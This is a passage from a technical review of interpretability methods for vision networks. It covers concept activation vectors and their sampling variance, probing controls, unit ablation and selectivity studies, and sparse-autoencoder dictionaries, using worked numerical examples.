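| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.498 | 1.6-fold |

Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance falls roughly as 1/N for every method, but the support vector machine, the default in the original software, seems to be an exception. Its variance fell by only about a third with thirty times as many random images. Part of the remaining variance may come from randomness in the training procedure, which more images wouldn't necessarily remove.

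The concept images are also a sample. *α-TCAV* gives the covariance of the difference of averages as Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂, where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the activations for the random and concept images, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images. Suppose both groups have a total variance of V and there are 50 concept images. The CAV's total variance is then V/50 + V/50 = 0.04V with 50 random images and 0.0202V with 5,000. An unlimited number of random images would only halve the variance from 0.04V to 0.02V. Repeated runs that reuse the same concept images, as in the original method, don't capture the uncertainty that comes from the choice of those images.

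### Why the score may not settle

The variance of an image's sensitivity falls at the same rate as the CAV's, but the TCAV score uses only the sign. Suppose that with unlimited images the CAV would be (1, 0), and that two actual samples give (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001). For four zebra images, the sensitivities are:

| Gradient of the zebra logit | With CAV (1, 0.001) | With CAV (1, −0.001) |
|---|---|---|
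| (3, 1) | 3.001 | 2.999 |
| (0, 2) | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| (0, 1) | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| (−2, 1) | −1.999 | −2.001 |
| **Average sensitivity** | 0.251 | 0.249 |
| **TCAV score** | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The two CAVs are almost identical, and so are the average sensitivities, but the scores lead to opposite conclusions. Training the CAV on more images would shrink the error in its second coordinate, but the error would still be positive about as often as negative. Testing more zebra images doesn't necessarily help either, because their sensitivities all depend on the same CAV and can change sign together.

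Strictly speaking, this goes on forever only if the true sensitivity is exactly zero. To see how slowly other images settle, suppose the estimated sensitivity follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√N. The probability of a positive sign is then Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 10, this gives:

| True sensitivity μ | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
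|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 84% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

An image whose sensitivity is ten times closer to zero needs a hundred times as many images for its sign to be equally reliable.

In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. The remaining variation differed widely between experiments. For the textures in ResNet-50, with logistic regression, the fitted curve levelled off at a standard deviation of about 0.04, which is too small to matter for most purposes. The standard deviation was 0.15 in one layer of a text classifier and, with support vector machines, reached 0.31 for the concept "male" in a small network that predicts income from personal data.

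They attribute the plateau largely to images with sensitivities near zero. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the fitted curve for the difference of averages has practically no plateau in the same layer of the text classifier. Some of the variation in the scores may therefore come from CAVs that are still unstable.

### A smooth score

*α-TCAV* replaces the sign with a smooth function. Where the ordinary score counts each image as 1 or 0, the new one averages

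Φ(αS)

over the class's images, where S is an image's sensitivity and α sets how steep the function is. A sensitivity of zero counts as 0.5. If αS is 1, the image counts as 0.84, and if it is −2, as 0.02. A very small α moves every image towards 0.5, while a very large one brings back the ordinary score.

The right steepness depends on how uncertain the sensitivity is, which differs between images. The recommended version therefore sets α = κ/τ for each image, where τ is the standard deviation of its sensitivity across samples and κ is the same for all images. For the difference of averages, τ is easy to estimate from the dot products of the image's gradient with the activations of every concept image and every random image. Dividing the variance of the dot products within each group by the group's size and adding the two results gives an estimate of τ².

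*α-TCAV* recommends two values of κ:

- **κ = 1**, which in the normal model above means α = √N/σ. Each image then counts as the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, assuming that all values were equally plausible beforehand.
- **κ = 1/√(s − 1)**, or α = √(N/(s − 1))/σ. This gives the same expected score as dividing the images into s equal batches, training a CAV on each and averaging the s TCAV scores, a procedure called Multi-TCAV.

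In the zebra example, suppose the error in the CAV's second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.001, so that the two uncertain images are one standard deviation from zero. With κ = 1, the scores for the two samples are 0.67 and 0.33 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. With κ = ½, which matches Multi-TCAV with five batches, they are 0.60 and 0.40.

This reduces the instability but doesn't remove it. As N grows, S and τ shrink together for an image with a true sensitivity of zero, so S/τ varies as much as before. The standard deviation of such an image's score therefore stays the same however many images one uses:

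| Method | Standard deviation for a neutral image |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.50 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.29 |
| Multi-TCAV, five batches | 0.22 |
| α-TCAV, κ = ½ | 0.18 |

With κ = 1, a neutral image's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.95 in one sample out of twenty. *α-TCAV* criticises the ordinary score because more data doesn't help with neutral concepts, but more data doesn't help under either of the paper's recommended settings either. Keeping α fixed as N grows would make a neutral image's score settle at 0.5, but the result for other images would then depend on an arbitrary choice of steepness.

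### One CAV or many?

Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random images among different numbers of runs and found that the variance of the average TCAV score fell roughly in proportion to the number of runs. They therefore recommend many runs with a modest number of images each. For uses that need a stable CAV, such as correcting a network's bias, they recommend training a single CAV on as many images as possible.

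*α-TCAV* argues against splitting the images into batches even when only the score matters. With s batches, each CAV uses 1/s of the images, so the standard deviation of each sensitivity is √s times as large and more signs come out wrong. Averaging the scores across batches makes the result more stable, but the wrong signs pull it towards 0.5, so it understates the evidence. For example, if an image's true sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero when one CAV uses all the images, the sign is right 98% of the time. With five batches, the sensitivity is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 standard deviations above zero, and the sign is right 81% of the time.

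A single CAV with κ = 1/√(s − 1) understates it by the same amount, but *α-TCAV* proves that its variance is never larger than Multi-TCAV's. For a neutral image, the variance is about a third smaller. The proof assumes that the CAVs are normally distributed with a known covariance, and that the CAV from all the images equals the average of the batch CAVs. The second assumption holds when the CAV is a difference of averages, but generally not when it comes from a support vector machine.

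The argument applies less directly to Kim and colleagues' original practice of drawing a new random set for each run. If random images are plentiful, adding runs doesn't make the sets smaller. But the average converges to a value that depends on the size of each set. In the normal model, if an image's true sensitivity is 0.1σ, the average approaches 0.76 with 50 images per set and 0.99 with 500. Two researchers using sets of different sizes could therefore each report a highly reproducible score and still disagree.

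*α-TCAV* tests these predictions on a ResNet-18 with bird photographs, using ten attributes and ten classes. It drew 250 samples for each setting, with 40, 160 or 400 images per sample, and compared the smooth scores with those from ordinary TCAV and from Multi-TCAV in five batches. Ordinary TCAV varied the most. The smooth version designed to match Multi-TCAV had nearly the same average and the lowest variance. Variance fell with more images for every method, including ordinary TCAV, so neutral images didn't dominate these class scores.

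Smoothing barely changed the ranking of the attributes, so it offers little to someone who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most.

### Images from another source

None of this corrects for an unsuitable source of images, as the bird experiment shows. One reference CAV was computed by comparing all birds with an attribute to all birds without it, so it could partly represent the species in which the attribute is common. Another was computed by comparing birds within each species and averaging the differences. The share of images with a positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two. For some of the smooth scores, the error relative to the within-species reference rose slightly as the sample grew, because less noise masked the systematic difference.

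*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared CAVs from ADE20K and Pascal, two of the collections that make up Broden. The network was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, and the 32 concepts tested were reasonably common in the two collections combined. The CAVs from both collections detected their concepts well, but the two CAVs for the same concept were nearly perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine of 0.08. The cosine was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

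Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that this is due to what the collections contain. For example, 12% of Pascal's images show dogs, compared with 0.5% of ADE20K's. Sampling noise may also contribute, since two CAVs from the same collection would differ. Comparing CAVs from two halves of each collection would show how much it contributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to the network's training images. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle what the concept should be compared with.

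The choice of non-concept images, which Schnoor and colleagues call rather arbitrary, affects some scores more than others. If a different choice moves the CAV by a vector **d**, each image's sensitivity changes by the dot product of its gradient and **d**. Sensitivities near zero are the most likely to change sign, so the concepts most vulnerable to sampling noise are often also the most vulnerable to a change in the source of non-concept images.

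### Reading a published score

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), Pfau, Young and colleagues tested GoogLeNet with concepts that seemed irrelevant to the class: textures for great white sharks and colours for aprons. The usual t-test found a significant effect every time.

They recommend a permutation test instead. It shuffles the labels of the concept images, trains CAVs on the shuffled labels and checks how often these give a score at least as far from 0.5 as the real CAV's score. For textures and sharks, this reduced the rate of significant results from 100% to 60%. The rate fell to 13% when they also replaced the derivative with the change in the class's probability after a larger step along the CAV. GoogLeNet may use texture to recognise sharks, so some of the significant results may be correct. But the t-test can't separate important concepts from unimportant ones when every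 result is significant.

A score close to 0 or 1 is fairly reliable if it persists with new concept images as well as new random ones. It then means that a small step along the CAV moves the class score in the same direction for nearly all of the class's images, at least for that layer and that kind of contrast image. A score of 1 from a single run is much less reliable, especially near the output, where the gradients may be so similar that a new CAV can flip the sign for every image at once. A gap between two concepts' scores is also fairly reliable if it is much larger than the variation between runs, but ranking a concept at 0.55 above one at 0.50 usually isn't.

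An average TCAV score near 0.5 is hard to interpret without the scores from the individual runs. If every run gives about 0.5, the result is stable and possibly important, because the concept may strongly raise the output for half the images and strongly lower it for the other half. If half the runs give 0 and half give 1, the sensitivities are probably too close to zero for their signs to mean anything, which suggests that the concept has little effect.

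## Does the network itself rely on many units, or only the probe?

Suppose a probe detects stripes with 70% accuracy from the best single unit and 90% accuracy from fifty units. The improvement shows that the other units carry information about stripes, but not that any later layer combines the fifty units as the probe does. The next layer might get its information about stripes only from the best single unit. For the same reason, Net2Vec's gains from combining filters don't show whether the network itself uses those combinations.

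Probes can miss information that a network uses and find information that it doesn't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes. This kind of network divides the image into patches, keeps separate activations for each patch, and takes its answer from an extra set of activations called the CLS token. They copied activations from one image to another and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the middle layers, copying the activations of a single patch that showed an object could change the count, although linear probes read the count poorly from such patches. In the final layers, probes read the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying their activations had no effect on the predicted count.

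The lack of effect in the final layers is partly due to the architecture, because only the CLS token can affect the answer after the patches last exchange information. But the CLS token showed a similar mismatch. Probes could read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, while copying it changed the prediction only in the final layers.

Recent studies of other kinds of network have found similar results. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku, removing the directions found by probes had about as much effect as removing random ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe for truthful and deceptive answers in language models, and concludes that many of the features the probe weighted don't drive the model's behaviour.

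### How much can a probe learn by itself?

A probe might also learn a concept from its training labels instead of finding it in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk in a language model. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word.

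| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| With one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The hidden layer barely helps with parts of speech, but it makes the probe much better at memorising. This supports using linear classifiers, as Net2Vec and TCAV do, although even the linear probe learned most of the random tags.

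The control also affects comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the model's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy and the control's was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The probe may do better on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there. Comparing a CAV's accuracy across layers of an image network could mislead in the same way.

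A control for images would need labels with some regularity, since no probe can predict labels chosen at random for each new photograph. One could assign a random yes or no to each of Broden's 468 scenes instead. If a probe learned these labels well, its accuracy on "snow" might come partly from recognising ski resorts and other snowy places individually. The probe could then need many units even if the network had a good snow unit.

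*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats a much higher score on a property than on the control as a sign that the network itself encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a high control score reflects only the probe. The random tags depend only on which word appears, and the network's activations contain that information, so the network may also contribute to the score. The paper introduces a different kind of probe, which scored 74% on random tags. It would be the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

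In any case, a control task can't show use. A probe can pass it by reading a unit that every later layer ignores.

### How far does TCAV's derivative answer the question?

TCAV measures an effect on the network's output, but only for the direction as a whole. Suppose the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the zebra logit is (1, 0) for every image. The sensitivity is always 0.6, so the TCAV score is 1, even though the second unit has no effect on the logit. A high score therefore shows that the CAV overlaps with something the network uses, but the network may not use the same combination of units. The separate terms of the dot product, 0.6 × 1 and 0.8 × 0, would show that only the first unit contributes, but TCAV keeps only the sign of their sum.

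The derivative also measures only the effect of small changes, so it fails to detect either unit's contribution in the earlier example, where the output is a + b, capped at 1, and both activations are 1.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses integrated gradients, a less local measure. It averages a unit's derivative as all the activations grow from zero to their actual values, then multiplies this average by the unit's activation. In the example, the output rises until both units reach ½ and then stays flat, so each unit has an average derivative of ½ and a contribution of ½. The contributions add up to the output of 1, whereas the derivative at the actual activations is zero for both units. The contributions depend on the choice of zero as the starting point.

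Melander and colleagues calculated how much each unit in selected layers of ResNet-50 contributed to the network's top answer for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In every layer they examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer units than the activations were. A strongly active unit could also lower the output. A probe can use all the activations, so it can easily draw on units that contribute little to the network's answer.

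### Switching off one unit

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. For each unit, they found the class with the highest average activation, m, and the average activation over all other classes, r. The unit's class selectivity is

(m − r) / (m + r)

A unit that averages 6 on zebras and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. Scores range from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a unit that responds to only one class.

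Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error rose on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase in error was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the error less. This negative correlation came mainly from the early layers. In the later layers of that network and of a ResNet-50, selectivity was unrelated to the increase in error. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network, but noted that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for features such as stripes.

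Their index is a weak measure of exclusivity when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to ten of them and not at all to the rest scores 0.98. The index also ignores the size of the response. A unit that averages 0.01 on one class and zero on the others scores 1, but removing it may make no difference.

The damage also depends on what replaces the unit's activation. Fixing units at their average activation did more harm than fixing them at zero, probably because a ReLU often outputs zero, while a constant average adds a weak false signal to every image.

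Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, looked at single classes instead. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they switched off a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

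Both results can be true because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by 23/365, or 0.06 points. If ten classes lose 10 points each, overall accuracy falls by 0.27 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel part of that. In the network's last convolutional layer, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point, but for more than half of the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

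Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that removing selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to hurt the class it affected most. A unit's IoU with its best-matching concept also predicted this damage, though less strongly.

The worst of 365 changes will usually be a loss just by chance, so these numbers need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. In AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing a unit generally hurt its worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. This extends the earlier rotation test from what units match to what the network uses, though random directions are still a weak baseline.

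The evidence on exclusivity is harder to interpret. The waterfall unit also mattered for fountains and hot springs, so it didn't serve only one class. But it may still have represented a single concept, such as falling water, that is useful for all three. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units mattered to most classes, some to a few and some to none.

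How much a network relies on single units also depends on its training. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout, which randomly switched off half the units in the last convolutional layer for each batch of images. Removing any one unit from this network did much less harm to the class it affected most, and Network Dissection found far fewer interpretable units in the layer. The network's accuracy was 2% lower.

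### Keeping only twenty units

Removing a unit tests whether the network needs it. To test whether a few units are *sufficient*, one has to keep them and remove the others. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did both in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using a VGG-16 that classifies 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much each one's removal hurt a class on the training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on other images, without retraining it. For ski resorts, the results were:

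| Units in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes gave similar results. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points. About 4% of the layer's units are therefore needed for a typical class and nearly sufficient for it, neither of which we can infer from the number of units a probe uses.

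However, the 20 units for a scene class are not comparable with the number of filters that Net2Vec needs for an object, because a scene involves several concepts. The four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, trees and houses. The class needs several units, but each of these could still be a single-unit code for its own concept. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) had already described objects as a distributed code for scenes in this sense. The units that mattered to many classes also matched concepts best, which makes sense if they represent things that appear in many scenes.

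The same paper has a more direct test, in a convolutional network that generates pictures of churches. Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed the 20 units, out of 512 in one layer, that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures, while the buildings stayed largely the same. Nearly half of the tree area remained, which is good evidence that the network spreads "tree" over more than 20 units, although a network that generates trees may code them differently from one that recognises them.

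### Are the object detectors any good at detecting objects?

In the 2014 work on scene networks, a unit counted as an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested about 5,200 AlexNet units on all 721,536 images that AlexNet classified correctly. For one unit, 59 of the top 60 images showed Monarch butterflies, which easily meets the 75% standard. But the top 60 included less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the collection, and 72 Monarch images didn't activate the unit at all.

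No unit separated a class perfectly from all the others, and the best unit ranked just 8% of a class's images above every image from other classes. By contrast, the index that Morcos and colleagues used was above 0.9 for 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested in one fully connected layer.

Gale and colleagues also found the best threshold for each unit, using the share of the class above the threshold minus the share of all other images above it. The best unit, another one for Monarchs, scored 0.91. They report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were *not* Monarchs, which sounds as if the unit responded to almost everything. In fact, a score of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the other images passed the threshold. Because there were about 580 other images for every Monarch, 9% would still be about 65,000 false alarms. (By this calculation, false alarms would make up at most about 98%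 of the images above the threshold, slightly less than the reported figure.)

The same arithmetic applies to an aeroplane unit that Bau, Zhu and colleagues describe as an object detector. A single threshold on the unit distinguished ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% accuracy, counting both groups equally. If it was equally accurate on both groups and each of the 1,000 classes is equally common, only about 1% of the images above the threshold would show aeroplanes. The unit carries a lot of information about aeroplanes but would be a poor aeroplane detector by itself. Whether to call it a "detector" is mostly a matter of definition, as Gale and colleagues acknowledge.

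Their test is strong evidence that single units aren't sufficient for ImageNet's object classes. It's weaker evidence about visual features, because a unit that perfectly detected orange and black wings would also fail as a Monarch detector. They suggest that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs. They also examined the units that Network Dissection ranked highest for buses in GoogLeNet and VGG-16, and none met the 75% standard. The labels may partly explain this result, since ImageNet gives each photograph one class, and a bus in the background of a photograph with another label counts as a false alarm.

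### Training a network to avoid selective units

Switching off a unit in a trained network can't show whether the network needed to develop such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded the units' average class selectivity, and trained 20 networks at each strength of this term.

In a ResNet-18 trained on small ImageNet pictures, penalizing selectivity lowered the units' average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. Even the weakest reward significantly lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy, and a strong one reduced it to about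 25%.

The penalty might have moved class information from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching each layer for the linear combinations with the highest class selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so such a move can't be the full explanation for the network as a whole. But in the last two convolutional layers, the highest selectivity they could find hardly changed. Object detectors are most common in the deepest convolutional layers, so the penalty is most likely to have turned single-unit codes into distributed ones there.

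Selectivity can also fall without any loss of information. If a unit averages 6 on one class and 2 on the others, its selectivity is 0.5. Adding 10 to all its activations lowers this to 4/28, or 0.14, but the next layer can cancel the addition with its bias. Leavitt and Morcos also compared the networks with a measure that ignores both rotations and shifts like this one. They still found differences, so rotations and shifts can't explain all of the change.

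These experiments show that a network can classify well without very selective units. An ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, as the ablations by Zhou and colleagues suggest. Selective units may also help a network learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data.

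### Removing a unit or a direction

Removing one unit may do no harm if other units carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit in a language model that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing this unit barely changed the model's predictions, but removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction.

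To remove a direction **v** of length one from activations **a**, one usually subtracts the part of **a** that lies along it:

**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **v**)**v**

Removing a direction can also mislead. In the earlier example, unit 1 is stripes plus brightness and unit 2 is brightness alone, so a striped image with a brightness of 5 has activations (6, 5). The best direction for reading stripes is about (0.71, −0.71), and removing it gives (5.5, 5.5). This changes an output that depends only on unit 2, although stripes never affected that output. Removing the stripes along the direction in which they actually change the activations would give (5, 5) and would not change that output. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) also found, in one test on a language model, that direction removal destroyed the target class and the other classes alike.

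For convolutional networks, the best recent evidence comes from Melander and colleagues, who removed groups of units from ResNet-50. They used a form of dictionary learning to find groups of units whose contributions tend to occur together, then picked the groups most closely associated with each class. Removing 2% of a layer's units greatly reduced accuracy on the class "black widow" and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected units, the network could classify the target class and little else. Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they needed to remove fewer units for the same effect when they chose them by contribution rather than by activation. This is direct evidence that the units whose activations best indicate a class aren't always the ones the network relies on most.

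*LINE* (2026) changes the image instead of the network. When an image generator removed a volcano from a photograph, the matching unit's activation in a ResNet-50 fell to nearly zero, and a steam-train unit behaved the same way. These edits show what activates the units, but not how later layers use them.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) raised the activations of single units and learned directions to compare their effects on the network's output. Using a quarter of each, they could steer the output towards about 1% of 5,000 concepts with single units and about 11% with learned directions. However, there were far more directions than units, and a similar proportion of each had a strong, focused effect.

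None of these experiments compares a concept's best unit with its Net2Vec or TCAV direction in the same convolutional network. For stripes, one could remove the best single unit, then the ten best units, and then the whole direction, measuring the effect on zebra classification each time. If removing one unit hurt classification nearly as much as removing the direction, the network would be relying mainly on that unit, even if a probe could use many. If only the larger removals hurt classification, the network would be relying on several units, though these might be copies of one another. To help distinguish copies from units that each carry a different part of the concept, one could keep one unit's stripe signal and remove it from all the others.

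## Do directions found without labels describe a network better than its units?

Net2Vec and TCAV start with a concept that a person has chosen and illustrated with examples. Dictionary learning starts with the activations alone. It looks for a set of directions, called a dictionary, such that each of a layer's activation patterns is roughly the sum of a few of them. If a network stores concepts along directions that don't match its units, dictionary learning might find those directions, including ones for concepts nobody thought to test.

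### Three features in two units

The main reason to expect such directions is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. Suppose a layer with two units stores three features: fur along (1, 0), wheels along (0, 1) and lettering along (0.6, 0.8). An image containing only lettering, at strength 5, has activations (3, 4).

Both units are polysemantic, because unit 1 responds to fur and lettering, and unit 2 to wheels and lettering. Lettering has a distributed code, since it activates both units. Detecting fur also takes both units, even though fur lies along unit 1's axis. Unit 1's activation is 3 for both fur of strength 3 and lettering of strength 5, so unit 2 is needed to distinguish them. A detector with weights (1, −0.75) outputs 3 for the fur and 0 for the lettering.

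Two activations can't determine the strengths of three features. The point (3, 4) could mean lettering of strength 5, or fur of strength 3 together with wheels of strength 4. Dictionary learning selects the explanation with fewer active features, which is sensible if most images contain only a few of them. But if a photograph of a dog next to a bicycle produced this point, the method would wrongly identify lettering. Klindt and colleagues cite compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, for the conditions under which this approach finds the true features. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so the result can't be checked directly.

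### Non-negative factorisation

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, apply dictionary learning to one class at a time. They take the images that the network assigns to a class, such as "chain saw", cut crops from them and enlarge the crops to the network's input size. For a convolutional network, they then average each unit's activations over positions. This gives a matrix A with one row for each of the n crops and one column for each of the p units. CRAFT approximates A by the product of two smaller matrices:

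(U, W) = arg min ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with every entry of U and W at least zero

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. Each of the r columns of W is a direction in activation space, and each row of U gives the strengths of these directions in one crop. The activations of crop i are therefore approximately

aᵢ ≈ Uᵢ₁w₁ + Uᵢ₂w₂ + … + Uᵢᵣwᵣ

Banning negative numbers prevents directions from cancelling each other out. Otherwise the method could build (3, 0) as 1.5 × (1, 1) + 1.5 × (1, −1), but under the ban only directions with a zero for unit 2 can produce it. This encourages zeros in both matrices, so each direction tends to involve only some of the units, and each crop only some of the directions.

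For "chain saw", the crops in which the directions were strongest seemed to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If a direction is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which that direction is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged several concepts into one.

CRAFT uses far fewer directions than the layer has units, so its results for a class can't show that the layer holds more features than units, even if the directions are easier to understand.

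### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder usually learns more directions than there are units, so it can represent superposition. It is a small network trained to reproduce another network's activations. In the notation of Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, slightly simplified, it turns the activations **a** into a longer list of strengths **z**, and turns these back into an approximation **â**:

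**z** = σ(W_enc(**a** − **b**_pre) + **b**_enc)

**â** = W_dec **z** + **b**_pre

The function σ is often a ReLU, and the **b** terms are constants. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. In a common version, training minimises

‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The penalty, scaled by λ, favours explanations with few or weak features. For the point (3, 4), the penalty is 5λ for lettering and 7λ for fur and wheels together, so training favours lettering. Other versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

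The encoder supplies the read-out directions from the discussion of TCAV, and the decoder supplies the pattern directions. To detect fur, the encoder can use the weights (1, −0.75), while the decoder adds fur back along (1, 0).

However, neither the formula nor the penalty refers to human concepts. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that even if a dictionary has many nearly perpendicular directions and only a few are active at a time, people may not be able to understand them.

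### Directions without names

The results have the same form as the vectors from Net2Vec and TCAV, and one can take the derivative of a class's logit along them just as with a CAV. Fel and colleagues even call the columns of W "Concept Activation Vectors". (They measure importance differently, by how much the output varies when the strengths vary, because they consider gradients too noisy.)

These directions are not tied to concepts named in advance, so a dictionary may contain no direction for stripes, or several for different kinds of stripe. People have to name each direction afterwards, usually by looking at the images in which it is strongest. The same kind of judgement made Szegedy's random directions look meaningful in 2013. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that such features have no correct label to check against,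 and that many are too fine-grained for words or still polysemantic.

Dictionaries are also harder to compare with Net2Vec because their directions have no names. A direction's weights show how many units it involves, but this is the number of units needed to code "dog" only if the direction represents "dog".

However, the method can reveal concepts nobody would have thought to test. Fel and colleagues examined why a ResNet50 had classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential directions seemed to stand for dirt and ski pants, which are common in pictures of people using shovels. TCAV is much less useful for finding unexpected problems, so researchers could use a dictionary to find candidate concepts and then test them with TCAV.

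### Missing curve detectors

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Earlier researchers had studied this network unit by unit and found units that respond to curves, each preferring a particular orientation, but they found no unit for some orientations.

The autoencoder's directions included close matches for the known curve units and new detectors that filled several of the gaps. The matches are evidence for units, since the autoencoder's directions could have pointed anywhere but these lay close to the axes of single units. The new detectors suggest that the network also codes some curves in combinations of units. However, orientation is continuous, and a dictionary with eight times as many directions as units can divide it more finely, so the number of curve directions may partly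 reflect the dictionary's size.

Other units split into several features. One, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. Another, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, split into two single-curve detectors and a third direction that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that this third direction was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty λ. The double-curve direction became weaker and the single-curve ones stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the features found depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

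These are selected examples. Gorton believes that they reflect a general trend but doesn't try to establish this systematically.

InceptionV1's layers have parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton's first autoencoders for two of the layers each covered only one branch. Later in the same paper, Gorton trained an autoencoder on all branches of a layer together and found that many features were spread across branches. Even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the branch with 5 × 5 filters. An analysis of one branch can therefore miss part of a feature's code.

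### Do people find the directions easier to understand?

Klindt and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, linear combinations of units in convolutional networks were on average more interpretable than single units. The most direct test with people is *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024, revised March 2026). They recruited 481 people online for three experiments with ResNet50 and VGG16, and analysed the answers of the 392 who met their standards.

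In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine that activated it very little. The participant then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones. Participants should choose correctly if they see a clear common pattern, and have to guess if they see none. Each participant did 40 trials, all with units or all with directions.

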